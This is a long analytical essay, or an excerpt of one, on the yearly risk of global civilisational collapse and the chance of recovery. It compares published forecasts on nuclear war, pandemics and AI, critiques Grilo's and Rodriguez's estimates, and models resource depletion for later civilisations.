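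A large 2024 survey, Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, asked about deaths instead of detonations. The 110 experts gave a median probability of 5% that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median among 41 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, was 1%. Over about 21 years, these probabilities are equivalent to 0.24% and 0.05% a year. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation (Open Nuclear Network, 2024).

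Ten million deaths would be about 0.1% of the world's population, so many events that meet this definition would fall far short of a collapse. The medians can also understate the risk, because calculating an expected loss requires the mean of everyone's probabilities, and a minority of very high answers can raise the mean well above the median.

Anyone estimating r from near misses has to know how many of them would have gone beyond a single launch and become a large war. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study of how closely skilled forecasters and subject experts agree on the chance of nuclear use and on what would follow. More work of this kind would help in estimating r.

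### Pandemics and artificial intelligence

Metaculus forecasters give a 33% chance that the human population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. If it does, they think there is a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen will be the cause. Shulman and Thornley multiply the two to get 7.6%, or about 0.1% a year. In a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, the median participant put the chance of an engineered pandemic killing at least a billion people before 2100 at 10%, or 0.11% a year, and the chance of one causing extinction at 2%, or 0.02% a year.

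Arepo uses the 7.6% but acknowledges that a 10% fall in population may be too small to cause civilisation to collapse. A pandemic on that scale would kill some 800 million people but leave every power station and factory standing. To cause a collapse, a pandemic would probably have to kill a much larger share of the population, or frighten so many essential workers into staying at home that food and electricity supplies failed.

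The estimates for artificial intelligence cover the risk of existential catastrophe. Ord puts it at 10% over the next century, multiplying a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by a 20% chance that it then leads to catastrophe. In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put it at more than 10% by 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was 5% for extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date specified.

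Arepo puts the risk from AI at 0.07% a year. This figure probably derives from this survey, since 5% spread over 75 years is about 0.07% a year. Ord's estimate of 0.105% a year and Carlsmith's of at least 0.21% are both higher than Arepo's, though Arepo describes them as about ten times lower.

The estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI explain Arepo's two lower rates. Each comes to roughly 0.1% a year, for a total of 0.3%, and more optimistic readings give a total of 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley do a similar calculation with Ord's figures. With a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war, the chance of avoiding all three for a century is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%. The remaining 17% risk over the century is equivalent to about 0.19% a year.

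Both sums mix different events. The nuclear figures are for wars, some of which would not cause a collapse. The AI figures are mainly for outcomes that would leave no free human survivors to rebuild, which are as bad as extinction on this reckoning. Estimating r for collapse alone means removing most of the AI risk, which would bring Arepo's 0.3% down to about 0.2%, and then allowing for wars and pandemics that civilisation survives. An AI system could also cause a collapse without killing everyone, for example by triggering a nuclear launch or shutting down communications, but none of these estimates gives a separate figure for that.

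### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, that asked for separate forecasts of catastrophe and extinction. It brought together superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, tried to persuade one another, and revised their answers.

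The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of one by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. For extinction by the same date, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. If the risk is constant over the 78 years from 2023, the experts' medians imply a yearly risk of 0.29% for catastrophe and 0.08% for extinction, and the superforecasters' imply 0.12% and 0.01%.

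The gap between catastrophe and extinction was much wider for nuclear war. Experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8% and the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, a ratio of about 15 to 1. Superforecasters put them at 4% and 0.074%, a ratio of about 54 to 1. Most nuclear catastrophes short of extinction would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and an unknown share of them would cause civilisation to collapse.

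*What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that the tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were alive. Some participants described a collapse when explaining why they did not expect extinction. They argued that people would survive in New Zealand, on Pacific islands or in caves, and one team imagined survivors living at "Neolithic standards". Their very low extinction estimates are therefore compatible with a much higher risk of collapse.

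Both groups expected the yearly risk to grow. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 0.001% by 2030 and 0.074% by 2100, so their average yearly rate to 2100 is nearly eight times their rate to 2030. The nuclear experts' rate nearly triples. Both groups expected the number of warheads worldwide to change little by 2040, so they must have thought that wars would become more frequent or more destructive for other reasons, or that humanity would become less able to survive them.

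It is hard to know how much weight these numbers deserve. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years. Experts know more about the subject, but people who already think a danger is large may be more likely to make a career of studying it. In comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of the organisers said the team was surprised by how much the question's format affected answers in a parallel survey of the public. The organiser expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but added that there was very little research on forecasting low probabilities.

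No later round of the tournament has replaced these figures. The closest update on nuclear war is Open Nuclear Network's 2024 survey, but its results are not directly comparable because its threshold of 10 million deaths is about 80 times lower than the tournament's 10% of humanity.

### Grilo's very low estimates

Vasco Grilo, a frequent author on the EA Forum, has put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in 10¹², or one in 170 billion. His earlier estimate, in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022), was 0.3% this century, based mostly on Metaculus forecasts and Rodriguez's guesses about who would survive. That is about 0.004% a year, over six million times his later figure.

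His inputs in 2022 included a 9.6% chance that nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity this century, and a 0.4% chance that it would kill more than 95%. He noticed that the Metaculus forecasts contradicted each other, because they put the chance of AI killing over 95% of people at 7.2%, but the chance of that many deaths from any cause at only 4.2%.

The later estimate draws partly on the history of war. Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction*, uses a record of conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000 to estimate how likely a year with far more deaths would be. The record is incomplete, so he corrects it using a guess from its compiler, Peter Brecke, that it captures about 4% of deaths in 1400 and nearly all by 2000. In the worst year of the corrected data, just under 1% of humanity died. Extinction would be a hundred times worse, so the estimate depends almost entirely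 on how one extrapolates.

Grilo fitted 111 types of statistical distribution to the deadliest tenth of the 601 years in his data. Half of the distributions gave a yearly extinction risk that was zero or too small for the software to distinguish from zero, but the highest estimate was about 5%. He rightly rejects 5%, since at that rate humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving all 601 years.

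He puts more trust in the Pareto distribution, which researchers often use for rare and extreme events. If X is the share of humanity that dies in conflict in a year, it has the form

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

where m sets the scale and α sets how quickly larger death tolls become rarer. If α is 2, a death toll ten times larger is 100 times rarer. If α is 4, it is 10,000 times rarer. Extinction means that X reaches 1, so its probability is m^α.

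Grilo's result depends on which years he includes. When he fits the curve to about half of them, he gets a yearly extinction risk of around 0.01%. Stephen Clare, who fitted a Pareto distribution to different data on wars, reached a similar 0.0124%. When Grilo uses only the 32 worst years, in which frequency falls much faster as death tolls rise, he gets 9 in a trillion.

A rough reconstruction shows how sensitive the estimate is to α. In each of those 32 years, about 5% of the total, conflict killed at least 0.4% of humanity. Extinction would kill 250 times that share. If α is 4, a year that bad is 250⁴ times rarer, which gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 10¹¹. If α is 2, the risk is nearly one in a million, some 60,000 times higher. Grilo argues that the worst years are the most relevant to extinction, and that 32 of them are enough. But none of those years included a nuclear exchange between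 two nuclear-armed powers, and the figures for the earlier ones depend on corrections that Brecke himself regarded as little better than a wild guess.

For nuclear war in particular, Grilo also worked forward from its causes:

1.31% × 4.22% × 0.0001% ≈ 5.5 in 10¹⁰ a year

The 1.31% is the yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, taken from a Metaculus forecast. The 4.22% is the chance that the world would then be unable to produce enough food, which he found by simulating the number of detonations and the amount of smoke. The last factor, one in a million, is the chance that such a food shortage would lead to extinction. He multiplied the three factors, then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the result and an earlier estimate of 6 in 10¹⁴ from the history of war, which gave 6 in 10¹².

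The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest part. Grilo chose it because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. As a commenter objected, this is the risk in an ordinary year, not in a year when the world cannot feed itself. Using the same number for both assumes that a global famine adds nothing to the risk of extinction. Grilo replied that he meant the figure to allow for unknown factors, and that he would have chosen a lower one without them.

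A geometric mean is also the wrong way to combine probabilities when calculating expected value. If each estimate is equally likely to be right, the overall risk is their ordinary average, nearly 3 in 10¹⁰, about 47 times his answer.

Model uncertainty raises the figure much further. Another commenter pointed out that if there is a 10% chance that the true yearly risk exceeds 0.001%, the overall risk is at least 0.0001%, or one in a million. To keep the estimate at 6 in 10¹², Grilo would have to think there was less than one chance in a million that the true risk was as high as 0.001%. The same commenter recalled that before the financial crisis, a standard model of mortgage securities made default look almost impossible, but the model was wrong and the securities defaulted.

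Grilo answered that uncertainty does not always justify a high estimate. Human bodies are complicated too, he argued, but nobody thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone will grow to ten metres. He added that a model deserves less weight if it implies a risk of extinction that history makes implausible. The comparison with height is unconvincing because people know, even without statistics, why muscle and bone could not support a ten-metre body. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a large nuclear war would do. History may well justify giving pessimistic models little weight, but it hardly justifies a weight below one in a million.

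The true risk may still be lower than the XPT's estimate. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* puts the chance that nuclear weapons alone will directly cause extinction by 2100 at well below 0.1%, and so judges work on nuclear risk mainly by the casualties and disruption it would prevent. This position is much more moderate than Grilo's.

In any case, Grilo's extinction figure has almost no bearing on r. His 1.31% for a nuclear detonation is practically the same as the 1.3% for nuclear war that Arepo derives from near misses. The enormous difference in their conclusions arises from what they think happens afterwards. If one stops Grilo's calculation before the last factor, it gives a 0.055% yearly chance of a nuclear war after which the world cannot produce enough food. That is close to Ord's figure for full-scale nuclear war, and many people would expect a famine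 on that scale to threaten civilisation. (Grilo himself thinks a global collapse very unlikely. He notes that the largest area any country could destroy in a first strike is smaller than Portugal.)

### Ord's table

The best-known list of risks is Ord's table in *The Precipice*, which gives the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source over the next century. Ord's definition leaves out every collapse from which humanity recovers, even if recovery takes many thousands of years, so converting the table's entries to yearly rates would not give r.

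The omission matters most for nuclear war. Ord puts the existential risk from it at about 1 in 1,000 over the century, but the chance of a full-scale war at 5%, about 50 times as high. His estimate of the chance of collapse must lie between the two.

Ord has since given enough information to estimate the chance that nuclear war causes a collapse. He explained that for several risks, including nuclear war, his working assumption was that a collapse was about ten times as likely as direct extinction and that humanity had a 90% chance of recovering from it. If the chance of direct extinction is d, the chance of a collapse is 10d and the chance of a collapse without recovery is d. Direct extinction and collapse without recovery together make up the existential risk of 0.1% in his table, so d is 0.05%. The chance of a collapse is therefore 0.5% per century, five times the entry in the table, or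 0.005% a year. This implies that about one full-scale nuclear war in ten would cause a collapse.

However, Ord's table overstates the risk from AI if someone reads it as a list of collapse risks. Most of the 10% is for outcomes in which humans die out or permanently lose control, and so could not rebuild. The table puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war. In a table of collapse risks, the difference would be far smaller, and nuclear war might well rank first.

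### The estimates side by side

Arepo's rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1.6% are best read as rates of events that might cause a collapse, so converting them to values of r requires a guess about how often such events would cause one. Suppose that the yearly risk is between 0.05% and 0.4% for a large nuclear war and 0.1% for a pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and that 10% to 50% of either kind of event would cause a collapse. Then r is between about 0.015% and 0.25%. On these assumptions, the 0.1% that Arepo presents as optimistic is a middling estimate, and 0.3% is high. For r to be 1.6%, the most alarming reading of the near misses would have to be correct, and any nuclear war would have to be almost certain to end industry worldwide.

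| Source | Event measured | Method | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Extinction, natural causes | 200,000 years of survival | Probably below 0.0011% |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Extinction, natural causes | 2 million years of survival of the genus *Homo* | Probably below 0.00011% |
| Arepo | Trigger: nuclear war | Three near misses | 1.3% |
| Rodriguez | Trigger: US–Russian nuclear war | Combined forecasts | 0.38% |
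| Hellman | Trigger: US–Russian nuclear war after a Cuban-type crisis | Model of escalation | 0.02–0.5% |
| Metaculus | Trigger: thermonuclear war before 2070 | Forecasts | 0.26% |
| Ord | Trigger: full-scale nuclear war | Personal judgement | 0.05% |
| Open Nuclear Network, experts | 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | Survey | 0.24% |
| Open Nuclear Network, superforecasters | 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | Survey | 0.05% |
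| Metaculus | Engineered pathogen cuts population by 10% | Forecasts | 0.1% |
| XPT experts | Death of 10% of humanity, any cause | Tournament | 0.29% |
| XPT superforecasters | Death of 10% of humanity, any cause | Tournament | 0.12% |
| Grilo | World food shortage after nuclear war | Forecasts and simulation | 0.055% |
| Ord | Collapse from nuclear war | Inferred from his stated assumptions | 0.005% |
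| Arepo | Treated as collapse, any cause | Sum of published estimates | 0.1% and 0.3% |
| Shulman and Thornley, using Ord's figures | Nuclear war, or existential catastrophe from AI or pandemics | Sum of personal judgements | 0.19% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI | Personal judgement | 0.105% |
| XPT experts | Extinction, any cause | Tournament | 0.08% |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction, any cause | Tournament | 0.01% |
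| XPT nuclear experts | Extinction from nuclear war | Tournament | 0.007% |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction from nuclear war | Tournament | 0.0009% |
| Grilo | Extinction from nuclear war | Past conflicts and a chain of causes | 0.0000000006% |

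## Whether survivors would rebuild

To recover from a collapse, survivors must first stay alive in sufficient numbers and then regain farming and industry. The rebuilding probability is therefore a product:

q = P(humanity survives the collapse) × P(humanity recovers, given that it survives)

Luisa Rodriguez, whose estimate of famine deaths appeared earlier, has studied both steps in more detail than almost anyone. She published her work on survival in December 2020 and a rough draft on rebuilding in October 2022.

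### Staying alive

Rodriguez defines a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and government for more than six months. She asks whether humanity would then die out within about a generation, leaving out a second catastrophe or a decline over centuries. She considers three cases and gives each a verbal probability such as "very unlikely". Grilo quotes the numerical ranges these phrases stand for.

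| Share of people killed | Initial survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | 1–10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, more severe cooling | 10–30% |

The first case might be a pandemic, the second a nuclear war, and the third a war with both nuclear and biological weapons. Rodriguez thinks that even without damage to infrastructure or climate, extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

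These thresholds are low because a species can regrow from very few people. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews today descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the number needed for enough genetic diversity, at 100 to 1,000 people. A smaller population would suffer more inherited disease but would not necessarily die out.

Survivors would also have the contents of shops, granaries and fuel tanks. Rodriguez calls the time these supplies last the grace period, a term she takes from the writer Lewis Dartnell. People who have never grown food could use this time to learn how. The fewer the survivors, the longer it would last. In 2020 she estimated that leftover goods would support billions of people for several months to a year. A population of 800,000 would have at least 50 years' worth of even the scarcest supplies, so spoilage would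 limit how long their food lasted.

Luisa Rodriguez was less optimistic about food stocks in 2021 than she had been a year earlier. In an interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she says that grain would last only a week or two if half of humanity had died, but one to two years if it were shared among 1% of today's population.

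In her first case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects fighting over supplies to reduce four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. One commenter on her study thinks this is much too pessimistic, because halving the population would double the food stocks, good farmland and oil wells per person. The commenter adds that farming is only about 5% of the world economy, so there would be plenty of spare workers. Another commenter replies that many workers might stay at home, and that modern crops might yield little without fertiliser and pesticides. Their disagreement mainly affects whether a pandemic would cause a collapse, and how many people would die if it did.

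The second case adds a nuclear winter. In models of a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10°C in the Southern. Rodriguez expects the cold to lift within about ten years, and farming to remain possible during that time in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and central Africa. Fallout might be lethal across 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. She expects at least hundreds of thousands of people to survive, and possibly hundreds of millions.

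In the third case, the survivors might be too scattered to form viable populations. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez thinks that rivers, roads and abandoned cities would bring people together, and that signal fires or salvaged radios would help. Bands that feared infection might avoid each other for years, but she doubts that thousands of them would all stay apart for a generation.

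Her main reason for optimism is that there would be many separate groups. If there are n groups, and each independently dies out with probability p, then

P(extinction) = p^n

Suppose the 800,000 survivors form 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 90% chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. If each group's chance of dying out is 99%, the chance of extinction rises to 45%.

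The result depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. Suppose there is a 10% chance that conditions are terrible everywhere, perhaps because the winter lasts longer than expected, and that each group then has a 99.9% chance of dying out, compared with 89% otherwise. A typical group's overall chance of dying out is still 90%, but the chance of extinction is now about 9%, over 400 times higher than before.

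Some correlation of this kind seems likely. Rodriguez's argument depends on disasters being uneven, so that some regions escape the worst. But in a collapse in the strict sense, no region keeps its industry. A catastrophe that causes this has probably affected the world more evenly than most, so its survivors may be worse off than those of a typical disaster with the same death toll.

War among the survivors could also threaten many groups at once. Rodriguez expects most violence to end once the remaining people have enough to eat, and doubts that groups struggling to feed themselves could use weapons of mass destruction. One commenter objects that people also fight for revenge, and that some groups might regain access to such weapons before anyone restores law and order. Another thinks today's arsenals are even less likely to cause extinction than Rodriguez suggests, and worries more about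 future wars with millions of nuclear weapons and billions of drones built to hunt down survivors.

Grilo extended these estimates to other death tolls. For catastrophes that kill 95% to 100% of people and also wreck infrastructure and the climate, he gives an average extinction chance of 55%. This is the midpoint between his 10% chance at the lower end and certain extinction at the upper end. But in his model the chance is only 17% when 99.99% of people have died, so the average across the range should be about 14%.

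None of these figures is precise. Rodriguez says she spent only an hour or two on conflict and about an hour on whether scattered groups would meet. Such estimates are also hard to test against experience because, as *Extinction of the human species* points out, extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened. Her case for survival is still fairly convincing if millions of people remain, but much weaker if only tens of thousands do.

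### Regaining farming and industry

Only the recovery of technology counts towards q. MichaelA notes in *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* (2020) that political institutions and values might not return with it.

Rodriguez's draft on rebuilding assumes a very bad start, in which survivors have lost farming as well as industry and live by hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return quickly if the climate allows it. People in several separate regions invented it within about 5,000 years of each other, after the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago. This suggests that they had mainly lacked a mild and stable climate before then.

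The industrial revolution happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. This is only weak evidence that it needed extraordinary luck, because the world was already so connected that British methods spread before anyone else had much time to develop their own.

Economic historians disagree about how unusual the conditions that let Britain industrialise were. Some think industry needs little more than a growing population with money to spend. On this view, ancient Rome might have industrialised, and so might China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery. Others think abundant natural resources were also essential. The most pessimistic think industry also needed institutions and a culture that reward invention, and they see Britain's mixture of cheap coal, high wages, colonial wealth and scientific habits as rare.

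The Industrial Revolution happened only once, so it can't settle whether survivors would rebuild industry. Rodriguez guesses that if history were run again, industry would follow farming after an average of 10,000 years. If Britain was lucky, and only one rerun in ten would have industrialised as early, her estimate rises to about 90,000 years.

Survivors would not start from nothing, however. Rodriguez estimates how much five differences between their world and the ancient one would change the speed of recovery.

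| Difference from the first time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Fewer easily reached resources, but more leftover goods | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Surviving books and knowledge | 1.1–2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 times |
| Possible distrust of technology | 0.9–1 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 3, and the high ones 90. She therefore expects recovery to take 100 to 3,700 years in her main scenario and 1,000 to 33,000 years if Britain was very lucky.

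Books seem likely to survive and help people rebuild. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and some 80,000 of them are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. Leftover goods would help too. In the 1980s a machinist built a metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, which suggests that survivors could remake many tools without an industrial supply chain.

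People can lose skills even when examples of the finished product are all around them. Builders largely stopped making concrete structures after the Romans and did not master them again until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. Islanders in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. Small populations are especially at risk because most pupils are a little worse than their teacher, and a small group may contain no pupil who surpasses the teacher. Books help, but much of what a surgeon or a steelworker knows is hard to write down.

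The biggest factor in the table has the least evidence behind it. Rodriguez calls her estimate for institutions and values "very speculative". Without that factor, recovery would be somewhere between about half as fast as the first time and nine times as fast. If the first time took 10,000 years, recovery would take roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

### The chance of recovering in time

In the draft, a slow recovery is dangerous because an asteroid or a supervolcano might kill everyone first. Let T be the average number of years that recovery takes, and let μ be the yearly risk of natural extinction. If recovery has a chance of 1/T in any year and extinction has a chance of μ, then the chance that recovery comes first is

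P(recovery) = (1/T) ÷ (1/T + μ) = 1 ÷ (1 + μT)

This formula closely reproduces Rodriguez's grid of probabilities. She uses two of the extinction rates from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 870,000. The middle column below applies the formula to their intermediate rate, 1 in 87,000.

| Time to recover | Extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
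| 100–3,700 years (main scenario) | 81–99% | 96–99.9% | 99.6–99.99% |
| 1,000–33,000 years (Britain was very lucky) | 32–93% | 72–99% | 97–99.9% |
| 10,000 years (farming returns quickly, industry gets no head start) | 58% | 90% | 99% |
| 300,000 years (everything takes as long as the first time) | 4.5% | 22% | 74% |

Rodriguez's main estimate, a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery, comes from the right-hand column. The low figures in the left-hand column deserve little weight because they use 1 in 14,000, the most pessimistic of the three bounds. But a few hundred thousand survivors of a nuclear war could face a higher risk than humans did in the past, at least until their numbers grew.

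More seriously, the formula assumes that recovery will always come if people survive long enough. If the chance that a lasting barrier makes recovery impossible is b, every figure in the table has to be multiplied by 1 − b. A 10% chance of such a barrier would cap the probability of recovery at 90%, however low the natural risk.

When Rodriguez released the draft in 2022, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. She also said she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely, though she did not give a new probability. Her main reason was that extreme climate change might keep temperatures high for hundreds of thousands of years. If farming became much harder than it was for the first farmers, humanity could stagnate for millennia.

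### Doing without easy coal

An energy shortage could be another lasting barrier. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with today's resources, but below 90% once people have used up the most accessible fossil fuels, which implies that depletion would at least double the chance of failure. His reasons for optimism overlap with Rodriguez's, and MichaelA notes that some of Rodriguez's research went into the book.

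There is still a lot of accessible coal. Rodriguez gives the example of the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018. That is twice what Britain produced in 1850, a century into its industrial revolution. It is a surface mine, so survivors could reach the coal without very advanced technology.

Survivors could also use wood. Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, which Rodriguez summarises, explains how to bake wood in a sealed metal container and collect the vapours, which yield methanol for fuel, acetone for explosives and pitch for waterproofing. The process also leaves charcoal, which burns hotter than coal and is renewable. Rodriguez concludes that a lack of fossil fuels would not necessarily prevent industrialisation, because survivors could combine charcoal with water, wind and solar power.

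They would need a daunting amount of energy, though. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt hours a year from it. The average European uses about 40,000, counting all forms of energy, and the average American about 90,000. One windmill would therefore support roughly one person at a modern European standard. A recovering society could manage with much less, but making steel, brick and cement requires great heat, and growing enough trees to provide it would take land away from crops. Charcoal makes permanent stagnation less likely, but a recovery that relied on it might be slow.

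These arguments apply to a first collapse. Rodriguez thinks the remaining resources would be enough for one recovery and perhaps a few, but is much less sure they would be enough for many.

### What past recoveries show

Hiroshima and Nagasaki are among the most encouraging examples of recovery. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez says that about a third of their people died and that 90% of the buildings were burned or reduced to rubble. Trains were running again on about the second day, water pumps within a few days, and power in many of the surviving homes within about a month. But both cities could draw on railways, engineers and farms elsewhere in Japan, and survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such outside help.

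The Black Death is closer in scale. It killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans, and a commenter on Rodriguez points out that food production per person did not break down. But medieval Europe had far fewer systems that needed thousands of specialists. Most people already farmed, and a village that lost half its inhabitants still had its fields, animals and ploughs.

Luke Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that a modern collapse would be worse than past ones. One reason to agree is that people could often keep farming after an ancient empire fell, while most people today depend on distant suppliers for food, water and medicine. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that a productive society depends on many kinds of capital that fit together, so a large disruption can reduce output by far more than the direct damage alone would. For example, a power station is of little use without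 fuel, spare parts and trained staff.

This dependence makes collapse more damaging, but it does not show that recovery would fail. Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people still live by subsistence farming. A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave few specialists, but she says in the interview that many chemists with doctorates would still be alive. She also thinks the most useful knowledge tends to be the most widely known. For example, far more people understand germ theory than can perform brain surgery, and germ theory would save more lives.

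Population might also recover quickly. At 2.2% a year, the highest global growth rate on record, a population grows tenfold in just over a century. Rodriguez estimates that tenfold growth would take about 240 years at the rate of early farming societies. That implies nearly 1% a year, much faster than the world's population grew over most of its farming history. At 0.1% a year, it would take 2,300 years. Survivors with empty farmland and a basic knowledge of hygiene could probably grow in number faster than that, but rapid growth is not guaranteed.

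History gives good evidence that people can survive terrible losses, keep farming and rebuild states, but almost none about whether they could regain industry, because no industrial civilisation has collapsed worldwide. Regions that recovered from past disasters could also get goods, skills and migrants from neighbours who had escaped, which survivors of a worldwide collapse could not do.

### A range for q

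Any estimate of q has to combine these judgements. A commenter on MichaelA's post doubts that formal modelling is worth much, because the assumptions would almost entirely determine the answer. They would, but writing them down at least shows which ones matter.

Suppose there is a 2% to 10% chance that a lasting barrier prevents recovery. These numbers are guesses, but they are broadly in line with MacAskill's. Suppose also a 0.4% to 10% chance that humanity dies out before recovering. The lower figure assumes 3,700 years at a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000, and the higher assumes 10,000 years at 1 in 87,000. If humanity survives the collapse itself, the chance of recovery is then between 0.90 × 0.90 and 0.98 × 0.996, or about 81% to 98%. Multiplying this by the chances of survival implied by Rodriguez gives a range for each of her cases.

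| Type of catastrophe | Chance of survival | q |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills half of humanity | Above 99.99% | 81–98% |
| Nuclear war and winter that kill 90% | 90–99% | 73–97% |
| Nuclear and biological war that kills 99.99% | 70–90% | 57–88% |

The first row is probably too optimistic for a typical pandemic that causes a collapse, which would probably be deadlier or more disruptive than the one in her first case. The third row describes a catastrophe far worse than most that forecasters consider. For collapse in general, a reasonable range for q is about 75% to 97%, and a fair single estimate is 90%, which Ord used as a working assumption.

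In the first two cases, the uncertainty about rebuilding is larger than the uncertainty about survival. After a collapse in a much hotter world, q could also be well below this range. If there were an even chance that heat would permanently keep harvests too small to support industry, q would be at most 50%, however many people survived.

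## Why later civilisations might progress more slowly

A civilisation that recovers from a collapse has to begin its time of perils again. Arepo argues that it would take longer to reach security than today's civilisation will, because its predecessor would have taken the best resources. Friction, f, is the factor by which each collapse lengthens the next civilisation's time of perils. If the first civilisation needs N years, the kth needs

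years to security = N × f^(k − 1)

On Arepo's middle estimate, the first civilisation needs 155 years. The second would need 217 years with a friction of 1.4, 620 with a friction of 4, and nearly 2,500 with a friction of 16.

The argument for expecting f to be above 1 has four premises:

1. A civilisation uses the cheapest resources first.
2. It destroys some of them and scatters others so thinly that they are hard to collect again.
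3. Its successor therefore has to spend more energy and labour on the same progress.
4. Because progress costs more, the successor takes longer to reach security.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since people dig coal out of hillsides before they sink deep shafts. The other three are less certain, and how well they hold varies by resource.

### The apple tree

Arepo illustrates the argument with a civilisation that gets all its food from an enormously tall apple tree. People pick the lowest apples first and build longer ladders to reach the rest. They may never go hungry as long as the ladders keep improving. But if the civilisation falls and loses its ladders, its successor has to start again with short ones, which reach only the bare lower branches.

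In Arepo's example, f is 2 and the first civilisation strips the lowest 100 metres. The second takes twice as long and strips another 200, and the third strips another 400. Scarcity slows each later civilisation, which then uses up more because it takes longer. But these figures assume that every civilisation picks apples at the same yearly rate, and one with scarcer resources would probably be smaller or poorer. If the second civilisation progressed half as fast but also picked half as much each year, it would strip only another 100 metres, and the amount stripped would not grow from one civilisation to the next.

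In a comment on the essay, Michael Dickens objected that the parable is really about recovery. He argued that bare lower branches make it harder to rebuild the tall ladders, but once people have rebuilt them, they can reach the high apples as easily as their predecessors did. In the terms used here, the missing apples would lower q and leave f at 1.

Arepo accepted this as a good point about the parable, but maintained that progress beyond recovery could be harder too. Much of the difficulty might appear only when a civilisation runs out of technical information from its predecessors and has to invent things for itself. In the essay, Arepo also grants that a civilisation able to build solar panels or reactors could eventually produce as much of any key resource as it wanted. But Arepo worries about how long that would take, because every extra year carries a risk of collapse.

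Dickens's objection narrows the argument, since a shortage adds to f only if it still hinders people who have roughly the technology of 1945. But it does not defeat the argument, because people have spent the 80 years since then using up deposits that the engineers of 1945 could have reached. A later civilisation would enter the time of perils with roughly 1945 technology, but people with the technology of 2026 or later would already have used up deposits it could otherwise have reached.

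### Which resources would run short

| Resource | Consumed or dispersed | What remains | Possible replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | Consumed | Over a century of known reserves at today's rate of use, much of it near the surface | Charcoal; water, wind, solar and nuclear power |
| Oil and gas | Consumed | About 50 years of proven reserves at today's rate, little of it easy to reach | Liquid fuel from coal, alcohol from plants, electricity |
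| Uranium | Consumed | Over a century of known deposits at today's rate | Reactors that make fuel from the commoner form of uranium; renewable power |
| Phosphate rock | Dispersed | 260 to 1,390 years at today's rate | Bones, manure and sewage |
| Copper and other metals | Dispersed | Large deposits, but copper ore now averages less than 1% metal | Scrap; aluminium in place of copper wire |
| Soil | Partly consumed | Varies greatly by region | Fallow land, manure, crop rotation |
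| Stable climate | Degraded | Depends on emissions before the collapse | None, though farming can move |

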